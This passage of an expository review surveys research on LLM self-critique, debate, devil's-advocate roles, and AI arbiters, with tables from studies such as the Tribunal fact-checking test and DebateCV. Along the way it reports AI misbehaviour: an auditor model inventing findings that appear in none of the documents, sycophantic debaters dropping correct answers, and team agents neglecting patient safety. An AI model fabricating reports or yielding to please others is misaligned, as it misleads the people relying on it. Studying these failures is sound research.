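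Critics can also invent faults when a job is too big for them. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that had to find out-of-place phrases planted in large batches of documents. It found only 4 of the 144 and reported others that appeared in none of the documents, including "telepathic squirrel" and "flying pancake". The invented findings were as fluent and well organised as real ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that a demand for faults does the most damage when the model can't determine the right answer.

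### Correct answers spoiled by self-critique

Developers often have a model criticise its own answer and then revise it. If the model finds a fault that isn't there, it can change a right answer to a wrong one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened in five models working without outside help.

The table compares SAT problems with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark. In a SAT problem, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

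| Model | SAT: right answers spoiled | SAT: wrong answers repaired | BBEH: right answers spoiled | BBEH: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 35% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 100% | 3% | 25% |

Claude Haiku abandoned more than a third of its right answers on BBEH and none on SAT. This may be because it could check its SAT answers and so had no reason to doubt the right ones. But the procedures also differed, since the model wrote a separate critique before revising on BBEH and only looked at its answer again on SAT. Having to write a critique may therefore have led it to abandon some of its right answers on BBEH.

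Self-correction still raised accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark that Stav and colleagues scored this way, because most models had more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil. Changing a right answer to a wrong one isn't always a real loss, either. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku abandoned about three quarters of its right answers and still improved overall. It had initially got only 11% right, so many of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

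The correction procedure also matters a great deal. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of having models correct themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models averaged 86.5% without correction. The Self-Refine method raised this to 91.7%. Reflexion, another method, lowered it to 67.6% when used without outside tools but raised it to 89.9% with them. CR-Bench used a version of Reflexion for its second look, so its results may reflect that method as much as critics in general.

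Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports an even larger drop. Over five rounds of criticism, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 56.9% on visual tasks it had initially done well on, and rose from 0% to 60% on tasks it had initially failed. The company concludes that self-critique harms easy tasks and helps hard ones. But it sorted the tasks by the model's first results, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern, since a score of 98% has little room to rise and a score of zero cannot fall. There were also only 50 tasks, and the rise from zero reflects improvement on just three of them.

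A model can abandon a correct answer when a prompt merely hints that it is wrong. In a test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked, "Are you sure?" It abandoned none of its correct answers when the prompt criticized its reasoning without also telling it that it had been wrong. The suggestion of an error may therefore do more harm than the criticism itself, though 20 answers are too few to be confident.

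Models can also abandon a right answer when nobody has asked for criticism. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a reasoning model, R1-32B, went from a right answer to a wrong one when it was allowed to think for longer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered its answer and dropped it. On one counting problem, it correctly got 220, raised the possibility that it had double-counted, and changed its answer to 198. All 80 cases ended in a wrong answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often reconsidering helps. But they mean that a test of self-critique needs a comparison in which the model thinks for longer without being asked to criticize its answer.

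### An assistant that shows its work

A critic's verdict can also depend on what else is in its prompt, even when its role, instructions and the work under review stay the same. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five models that checked an assistant's recommendations. All five were given the role of independent quality-control reviewer and warned that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

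In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three criteria or one that is too expensive. The checker sees customer reviews, always including one that shows the second restaurant is too expensive. Chen and colleagues varied only the assistant's account of how it reached its choice. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a detailed account in which it also claimed to have double-checked one of the criteria.

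Such an account made the checkers stricter, though it might be expected to make them careless. They caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever the account, and nearly always named the criterion that was broken. But their false alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The decision criterion moved from −0.94 to about −1.6, while d' went from 2.42 to about 2.7. The rise in d' probably means nothing, because with almost no misses the estimate depends on a handful of verdicts.

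About 60% of the wrong rejections occurred because the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this problem. With the longest account, it cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, the most affected model. Even with the names added, more detail led to more false alarms in the three open-weight models. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the model's stated reason was that no review positively confirmed one of the criteria. A detailed account makes more claims, so a suspicious checker can find more of them unproven.

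The two proprietary models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were the least affected. Without the restaurant names, their false alarms rose by 8 and 11 points, less than half the average rise of the other three models and not statistically distinguishable from no change. Chen and colleagues describe them as robust. That may be right, but the test had only 19 tasks, so the margins of error are wide, and both models' results are also compatible with a rise as large as the 21 points seen in Gemma 3 27B.

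### A critic that has just made a repair

Earlier text can also make a critic more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open-weight models on checking maths solutions from ProcessBench. In some trials, the conversation began with an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then repaired it (or confirmed that it needed no repair). In others, it began with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The request to check the new solution was exactly the same in both cases.

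After the checking and repair, false alarms were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after the unrelated exchange. They were lower for all three models and all five wordings of the request. Compared with no earlier exchange, the criterion (c) moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the change was statistically reliable in 13. Sensitivity (d') didn't change reliably in any, though the test was only half as good at detecting changes in d' as in c.

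Finding and repairing a real error made Ministral 3 14B more lenient still, by another 4 to 6 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri couldn't identify a single cause, because different parts of the exchange mattered for different models. Two Gemma models didn't show the effect, and one of them raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers had already excluded both because even explicit orders to be strict or lenient hardly affected them.

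Leniency was an improvement here. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 of the objections were wrong. But letting the models reason before answering helped far more. It cut false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% in one Qwen model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other. After that, the earlier repair lowered them by only about one more percentage point.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also point out a weakness in the code experiment. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict and the fix in the same response, so the longer output format, rather than the prospect of a repair, could have caused the extra rejections. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's own test kept the format fixed and changed only one sentence about what would happen after the check. Saying that the model itself, rather than another model, would do the repair changed false alarms by less than half a point. Qwen3.6-27B's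 false alarm rate was about three points higher when a repair would follow only if it reported an error than when a repair would follow regardless. The full prompt in the code experiment also makes the repair depend on the verdict, since only a "no" leads to a fix. The prospect of a repair may therefore encourage some rejections, but a three-point effect in one model is far too small to explain GPT-4o's 47-point rise.

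## Opposing roles in debates between models

A devil's advocate is a member of a group who argues against the favoured option, whether or not they believe the objections. Groups appoint one to keep people from agreeing too soon. Some AI systems copy the idea by having one model argue for a claim, another argue against it, and a third judge the debate. The judge must work out whether an objection reflects the evidence or only the opposing model's assigned role.

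### Sincere and assigned dissent among people

Experiments on people suggest that assigned dissent helps groups less than sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really held a minority view with devil's advocates. The rest of the group either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. The sincere dissenters did more for the quantity and quality of the group's solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. In an earlier study by Nemeth's team, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view.

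The difference needn't come from the arguments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The other people's arguments were preprogrammed. One of them disagreed with the participant, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same words in both versions. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

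Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but identified better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, which builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Both methods assign the dissent, so the result doesn't contradict Nemeth.

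An AI can also play devil's advocate to people. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". An AI that questioned the majority's view every eight messages made the atmosphere more open and people more satisfied. When the AI also presented the junior's private objections as its own, the juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. These results are about how people felt, which doesn't establish whether they made better decisions.

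### What an objection is worth

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a debate between models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. In some, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and no model has a side. In others, the models argue back and forth until a judge decides the outcome. Most designs share a few features, which researchers have adopted more by convention than by comparing the alternatives.

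If two models read the same evidence and independently reach different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and the question deserves a second look. This is probably the closest that models come to sincere dissent. But if the prompt told one of them to object, the disagreement by itself shows only that the model followed its instructions.

Suppose that half of the claims in a set are flawed, so the odds that any one of them is flawed are 1 to 1. When a challenger objects, a judge should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the challenger's rate of objecting to flawed claims divided by its rate of objecting to sound ones:

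$$\text{selective challenger:}\quad \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 4, \quad \text{so the chance of a flaw rises from 50\% to 80\%}$$

$$\text{automatic challenger:}\quad \frac{0.98}{0.98} = 1, \quad \text{so the chance of a flaw stays at 50\%}$$

The selective challenger has the same rates as the neutral judge in the first section's example, where the harsh judge has a ratio of about 2.2. A judge that mistakes an automatic challenger for a selective one will raise its estimated probability of a flaw to 80%, even though the challenge provided no information.

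The ratio applies only to the fact that the challenger objected. A challenger that objects automatically might still point to a real error, which will help a judge that can check the objection. Assigning a model to object is therefore most useful when the judge can easily verify the objections, and most dangerous when the judge has to rely on how convincing they sound.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

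Models in a debate may also have the opposite problem and give in too easily. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used eight system prompts to vary this tendency in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. At one extreme, the "peacemaker" prompt describes the model as sycophantic and gives it the main goal of pleasing the other agents, even at the expense of accuracy. The "troublemaker" prompt, at the other extreme, instructs the model to put accuracy and honesty first even if that means disagreeing.

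Despite its name, the troublemaker is not told to object. It is more like a sincere dissenter than a devil's advocate, so the study tests what happens when models are too agreeable and provides little evidence about what happens when they are told to disagree.

Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debated in groups of two or three. They answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and MMLU Pro, which tests academic knowledge. Each model then read the others' answers and could revise its own, for five rounds.

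Even without personas, debating models often failed to agree on a right answer that at least one of them had started with. Yao and colleagues looked at questions where the debaters initially disagreed and at least one was right. Pairs failed to agree on the right answer in 55 to 86% of these cases, and groups of three in 27 to 52%. These figures include debates that ended without agreement, so the debaters hadn't always abandoned a right answer. Pairs scored 81.0 to 83.7% on CommonsenseQA, lower than Llama alone (85.0%) or Qwen alone (85.5%).

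Groups of three did better. On MMLU Pro, two Qwens and a Llama reached 73.0%, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. A vote on their first answers might have produced much of this gain. Other studies have found that voting accounts for most of the improvement from debate, and in SLMJury, discussion made panels of judges less accurate.

The personas had less effect than the paper's title suggests. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen models scored 83.62% without personas and between 81.98% and 83.87% across 45 combinations of personas. The best combination got about three more questions right, out of some 1,200, than the models did without personas. The worst was two peacemakers. Qwen paired with Llama scored 81.00% without personas and between 78.95% and 82.06% across 81 combinations, and did best when both were troublemakers. On MMLU Pro, the same pair's best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart.

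Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, partly because a mixture did best in debates between three models. But with so many combinations, some will beat the baseline by luck. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

Debaters that abandoned right answers more often also received higher sycophancy scores from GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation follows from how sycophancy was scored. GPT-5-mini checked whether debaters changed their answers to match the others, which includes dropping a right answer for an opponent's wrong one.

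In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave the personas to a judge, and accuracy hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed around 86 to 87%, even when the prompt told the judge to please the debaters. But the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so it couldn't please both sides when they disagreed.

Models have particular trouble correcting themselves when the majority is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), small teams of models solved logic puzzles about who is lying. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time when it began in a wrong majority, while the weaker Flash-Lite, in one line-up, did so only 3.6% of the time. Other things being equal, teams were about 8.5 points more accurate when there was no clear majority at the start. Nobody had told the models to disagree, so this result fits the idea that sincere dissent helps,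 though it is only a correlation.

### The Catfish Agent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added a designated dissenter to teams of models answering medical questions. They named it the Catfish Agent, after the story that putting a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving.

A moderator model first rates the difficulty of the case. In an easy case, the Catfish only comments on the moderator's diagnosis. In a harder one, it joins a group of specialist models and challenges weak reasoning. In the hardest cases, it moves between several teams and chooses its own medical specialty. It asks gentle questions if the group is starting to converge on thin evidence, and challenges the group outright if everyone has agreed quickly and uncritically.

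On a set of hard questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, teams of GPT-4o models answered 36% correctly without the Catfish and 50% with it. Accuracy was 39% with the Catfish placed only with the moderator, 44% with it only in the team, and 45% with it in both places but without the adjustments in tone.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that dissent is better than other ways of using more computation. AFlow, a method that automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts, reached 48% with the same model.

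Wang and colleagues blame the errors of earlier systems on "silent agreement", in which the models settle on an answer without real discussion. One such system, MedAgents, agreed silently on 64.0% of the MedQA questions and on 61.9% of those it got wrong, so its silent answers were wrong no more often than its other answers. In the three other comparisons, silent agreement was 2 to 7 percentage points more common among the errors than overall. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant link between silence and error, but it appears weak in these figures. The Catfish may help mainly by adding another careful review of the case.

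Unlike a challenger that always objects, the Catfish can decide not to. In a published example about kidney disease, it persuaded the first team to recommend a different drug, then chose not to challenge the second team. Its objections could therefore be evidence that a team is wrong. To know how strong that evidence is, we would need to compare how often it challenges teams that are wrong with how often it challenges teams that are right.

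### Both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that asking debaters how confident they are would rarely help a judge find the stronger side. They ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, the models privately gave a number for their chance of winning.

On average, the models put their own chance of winning at 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% but rose to 57.1%.

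Some of the rise may come from timing, because each model gave its estimate just after writing its newest speech and before seeing its opponent's. A sensible debater would expect a reply, but this order made each side's own case look fresher than its opponent's.

The experiment also can't show that having a side caused the overconfidence, because every model had a side. Testing this would have required a neutral model to read the same speeches and estimate each side's chances. Still, the models' overconfidence resembles that of the law students described earlier, who expected the side they had argued for to win.

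Asking the models to consider why their opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence to about 3 points. They still estimated their chance of winning at 70% on average, so the prompt mostly stopped the overconfidence from growing.

Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish which side had really won. They used a jury of AI models, but the jurors disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, even though Prasad and Nguyen had tried to balance the motions. The jury may have favoured the challenger's role, or the motions may have been harder to defend than they looked.

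### The Tribunal

The most careful test of opposing roles is the fact-checking study *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026). It compared a single judge, a vote and a procedure with several roles, called a Tribunal. All three received the same evidence, so no role could help by finding new information.

The 300 claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. The correct verdict was "supported" for 105, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. For each claim, the models usually received eight passages, a mix of the fact-checkers' evidence and passages about other claims.

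A Tribunal hearing has four stages:

1. An Advocate and a Challenger separately quote passages and state whether they support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the evidence.
3. An Auditor reads the quotations and decides whether they show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. It doesn't know who submitted a quotation or what they said it proved.
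4. The program accepts a finding only if the Auditor independently reached the same conclusion as the model that submitted it, and if the finding satisfies certain rules. It then works out the verdict from the accepted findings.

If any findings survive, the hearing ends in a "certificate", a verdict with its quotations attached. If none do, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information" when it stands alone. The Auditor isn't shown earlier scores because a model that sees one tends to drift towards it, even when told to ignore it.

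The Advocate and the Challenger have nearly the same prompt. Either may support or refute the claim, and neither may manufacture an opposing position. The prompts differ only in one line, where the Advocate is asked for the strongest case and the Challenger for counterevidence and missing context. This Challenger is therefore much milder than a devil's advocate.

The table gives the main results. The 9B and 27B models are versions of Qwen 3.5 with about 9 and 27 billion parameters. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write. A verdict counts as decided unless it is "not enough information".

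| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B Auditor | 153 | 149 | 79% | 17,449 |
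| Tribunal, 27B with a 9B Auditor | 161 | 156 | 81% | 16,510 |
| 9B judge corrected by 9B Tribunal certificates | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

The 9B judge was right on 186 claims. Asking it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised this to 196. Replacing its verdict whenever the 9B Tribunal issued a certificate gave 195 and took slightly more computation. The roles therefore improved accuracy about as much as repetition did. They also leave a record of quotations that a person can inspect, but nobody has yet checked whether the accepted findings justify their verdicts.

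The certificates also overturned seven of the judge's correct verdicts in the 9B version, or almost 4%. Across all six Tribunals, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 5.1%.

### Why the Tribunal abstained so often

On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, depending on which models filled the roles. When it reached a decision, it was about as accurate as a judge, but it abstained on almost half of the claims. The 9B Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the 9B judge answered correctly.

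Only two of the 958 certificates in the study had a verdict of "conflicting evidence", which requires accepted findings on both sides. The Tribunals got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, and they would have scored higher on a sample with fewer such claims.

Most rejected findings failed because the Auditor found the quotation inconclusive. Sometimes the Auditor agreed with the finding, but a rule in the program blocked it. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B judge, the 27B judge and a judge using Google's Gemma 4 31B all called the claim refuted. All six Tribunals abstained because the rules allow numbers to be compared only for a period named in the claim, and this claim didn't name one.

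### Why the Auditor mattered most

Changing the Auditor's model had a much larger effect than changing the Advocate's and the Challenger's. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95% of the claims, compared with 72 to 75% for two with the same Advocate and Challenger but Auditors of different sizes. When the findings came from the same 9B models, the 9B Auditor accepted 106 that supported a claim and the 27B Auditor accepted 68.

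In one case, the claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but referred to the men only as "the pair". The 9B judge labeled the claim supported, while the 27B and Gemma judges required evidence of the names. Likewise, the two Tribunals with a 9B Auditor issued a certificate, while the four with a 27B or Gemma Auditor abstained.

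The Advocate and the Challenger can only submit quotations, and the verdict depends on how the Auditor interprets them. Pavlíček and colleagues describe the procedure as close to a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. The 9B models submitted at least one finding for every claim, so the existence of a finding was as uninformative as an objection from the automatic challenger, and the result depended on whether the finding passed the audit.

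Even a poor Challenger did no visible harm. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was by far the worst judge, with 99 correct verdicts. The Tribunal that paired it as Challenger with a Gemma Auditor produced 531 findings, more than any other line-up. The Auditor and the rules rejected about half of them, and the outcomes matched those of the other Tribunal with a Gemma Auditor on 95% of the claims.

Larger Auditors weren't better. The 27B model was less likely to decide, both as an Auditor and as a judge, which lowered its accuracy because most of the claims had a definite answer. This indecision may be partly due to the prompts, which Pavlíček and colleagues had developed on the 9B model. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in all the models, so a larger model with reasoning might do better.

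A blinded Auditor can still misread the evidence. In a second test, the models received only passages about other claims, so they should usually have declined to decide. The 9B judge still decided on 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted that passage as refuting the claim, and the 9B Auditor agreed. The 27B Auditor rejected the same quotation.

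Pavlíček and colleagues varied the models in each role but not the wording of the roles, so we can't tell whether a Challenger told to oppose every claim would have changed the verdicts. The blind audit would probably limit any damage, since aggressive language wouldn't reach the Auditor and an invented quotation would fail the program's check.

### A role with responsibility

Roles can help when they make someone responsible for a problem that nobody else is responsible for. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so the program couldn't meet both targets, and the models had to choose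 between safety and cost.

A single model usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. Programs built by a single Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points more of the cases than programs built by a Mythos Preview team. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

Mutual criticism didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers had a dedicated reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager approve each piece of work, and then told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't work reliably either, and a group chat helped only partly, in two of the models.

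Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three of the five models. Combining the lead with a written safety document worked most reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to diffusion of responsibility. In a team, models were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a danger, they often treated it as someone else's job.

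This is good evidence that assigning a responsibility helps, but not that a role's name does. The safety lead had explicit instructions and authority that the reviewers lacked, and a coder with the same powers but no title might have done just as well.

The lead also didn't necessarily make the program better at recognising sepsis. Safety and cost were so closely linked in this task that programs differed more in how readily they treated patients than in how well they distinguished those with sepsis from those without.

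## Arbiters that split the difference or take sides

An arbiter can err by compromising when the evidence clearly favours one party, or by picking a winner when the evidence is mixed. People tend to picture an arbitrator or mediator as someone who finds the middle ground, so a model that had learned this stereotype would compromise too much. Some experiments on AI arbiters have found this, but others have found the opposite.

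### When is the midpoint right?

Splitting the difference is the best policy when two estimates are equally reliable. Suppose instead that two surveyors value a plot of land, in thousands of dollars. One says 100 and the other says 200. Neither is biased and their errors are independent, but the first surveyor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the second's have one of 30. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation). The variances are 100 and 900, so the first estimate gets nine times the weight of the second:

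$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 1 \times 200}{10} = 110$$

The error variance of this answer is 0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 900 = 90. For the midpoint, 150, it is 0.5² × 100 + 0.5² × 900 = 250. The midpoint is worse than ignoring the second surveyor, which would give a variance of 100. An arbiter that answers 150 discards the information it had about the surveyors' reliability, though its answer may look cautious.

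Two surveyors like these would disagree by 100 or more only about once in 600 valuations, so a good arbiter would suspect that one of them had made a mistake, such as measuring the wrong plot. In that case the true value is probably close to one of the two estimates, and 150 is an especially bad answer.

A yes-or-no question has no midpoint, so an arbiter that splits the difference gives a non-directional verdict, such as "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". "Conflicting evidence" is right when both sides have substantial evidence, but not when one side has a court record and the other has a rumour.

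### Do human arbitrators split the difference?

In the 1980s, economists argued about whether arbitrators split the difference, mostly using pay disputes between unions and employers. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, pointed out that awards near the midpoint are weak evidence of this, because the two parties probably choose their offers with the expected award in mind. If both expect a raise of 5%, the union might ask for 7% and the employer might offer 3%. An award of 5% would then be the midpoint even if the arbitrator never looked at the offers.

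Max Bazerman and Farber avoided this problem by writing the offers themselves. For *Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber, 1985), 64 arbitrators decided 25 invented disputes. The facts of the case influenced their awards more than the offers did, especially when the offers were far apart. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1986), they compared these decisions with ones where the arbitrator had to choose one of the two offers. Arbitrators seemed to have the same idea of a fair award in both settings, and when they couldn't compromise, they picked the offer closest to it.

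Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of four real disputes over police pay, Bloom sent arbitrators the same facts but different pairs of offers. In all four disputes, the average award rose when the average of the two offers rose, and Bloom found almost no evidence that arbitrators systematically considered the facts. But the awards varied a lot, so individual arbitrators may have studied the facts closely and weighed them differently. Most of the arbitrators Bloom wrote to never sent back a decision.

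Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. Bazerman and Farber chose offers that had no connection to the facts, and Bloom notes that 13% of the awards fell outside the range of the two offers, which rarely happens in real arbitration. So it isn't clear that human arbitrators fit the stereotype. A midpoint verdict from an AI arbiter is weak evidence that it splits the difference unless researchers hold the case evidence fixed and vary the parties' positions, as Bloom did.

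### A moderator that finds conflict where there is none

The best evidence that AI arbiters compromise too much comes from fact-checking. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DebateCV, a system in which one model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a Moderator gives the verdict. They tested it on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, the collection used in the Tribunal study, with the same four possible verdicts. GPT-4o-mini played the debaters, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B played the Moderator.

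The table shows results for evidence found by automatic search. The last two columns show how often each neutral verdict was given to claims with a different correct label.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Wrong "not enough evidence" | Wrong "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no debate | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained Moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, fine-tuned Moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

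The untrained Moderator was more accurate than the single model but about twice as likely to give a wrong neutral verdict. Only 38 of the 500 claims were labelled conflicting, and the Moderator wrongly gave that verdict to about 121 of the other 462. The correct label was "not enough evidence" for at most 35 of those 121, so at least 86 had a definite answer.

He and colleagues suggest that the Moderator was conforming to both debaters by avoiding any verdict that would contradict one of them. A simpler explanation is that one debater always had to object, like the automatic challenger in the previous section, and the Moderator may have treated this assigned disagreement as a conflict in the evidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations from an effect of the word "Moderator", because the single model had neither the debate nor the role.

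Debate sometimes helped the Moderator avoid wrongly calling evidence conflicting. One claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Without debate, a single model called the evidence conflicting because some sources gave October 27. In the debate, the opposing side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, and the Moderator correctly replied that the claim was about the confirmation itself.

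Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the wrong neutral verdicts. He and colleagues first trained the Moderator on debates it had judged correctly. For the debates it had misjudged, they then gave another model the correct verdict, had it write a justification, and trained the Moderator to prefer that justification to its own. The debate format probably contributed little to the improvement, since a single model fine-tuned without debates reached 70.2%.

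The fall from 26.2% to 1.5% doesn't prove that the Moderator became better at recognising conflict, because training may only have made it say "conflicting" less readily. A Moderator that never said "conflicting" would have a rate of zero, and it would lose at most 7.6 points of accuracy, since only 38 of these 500 claims are real conflicts. To tell which change occurred, we would also need to know how many of those 38 the trained Moderator still caught.

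### Compromise without an arbiter

Models also compromise when nobody has made them arbiters. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four models without assigning any roles. The members discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table shows the percentage they answered correctly out of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

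| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | At least one member right | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 | 18.1% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 20.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 41.1% |

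The losses of 6.3% to 41.1% are relative to the best member on each question. A team could only match that standard by always knowing which member was right, even when that member had guessed. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost no more than two points on four of the five benchmarks. When the researchers told a team which member had the most expertise on a question, it beat the best single model on four of the five, but in practice nobody would know which member that was.

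Most of the questions have one right answer and no halfway option, so these losses aren't direct evidence of compromise either. The evidence for compromise comes from ranking tasks. In one, a team of models ranked 15 items by usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon, and one member had NASA's expert information. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's. In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list. Another model acknowledged the argument and then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

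Teams did worse when the non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the team's shortfall) and better when they deferred to the expert more often (−0.44). A task about choosing a student president gave similar results, and the results of a third task were in the same direction but not statistically significant. These are only correlations, and another factor, such as an expert that argued badly, might have caused both the compromises and the errors.

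Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but they didn't test this. Compromising also protected the teams against sabotage. When the researchers told one member to push for the worst possible ranking, the results hardly suffered. Averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's, so it is a reasonable policy for a team that, unlike these, doesn't know which one it is listening to.

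An arbiter that gives a score may also end up in the middle because it avoids the ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for dementia, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5, and a 5 to only 22. It did not always avoid the top score, however, and gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4.

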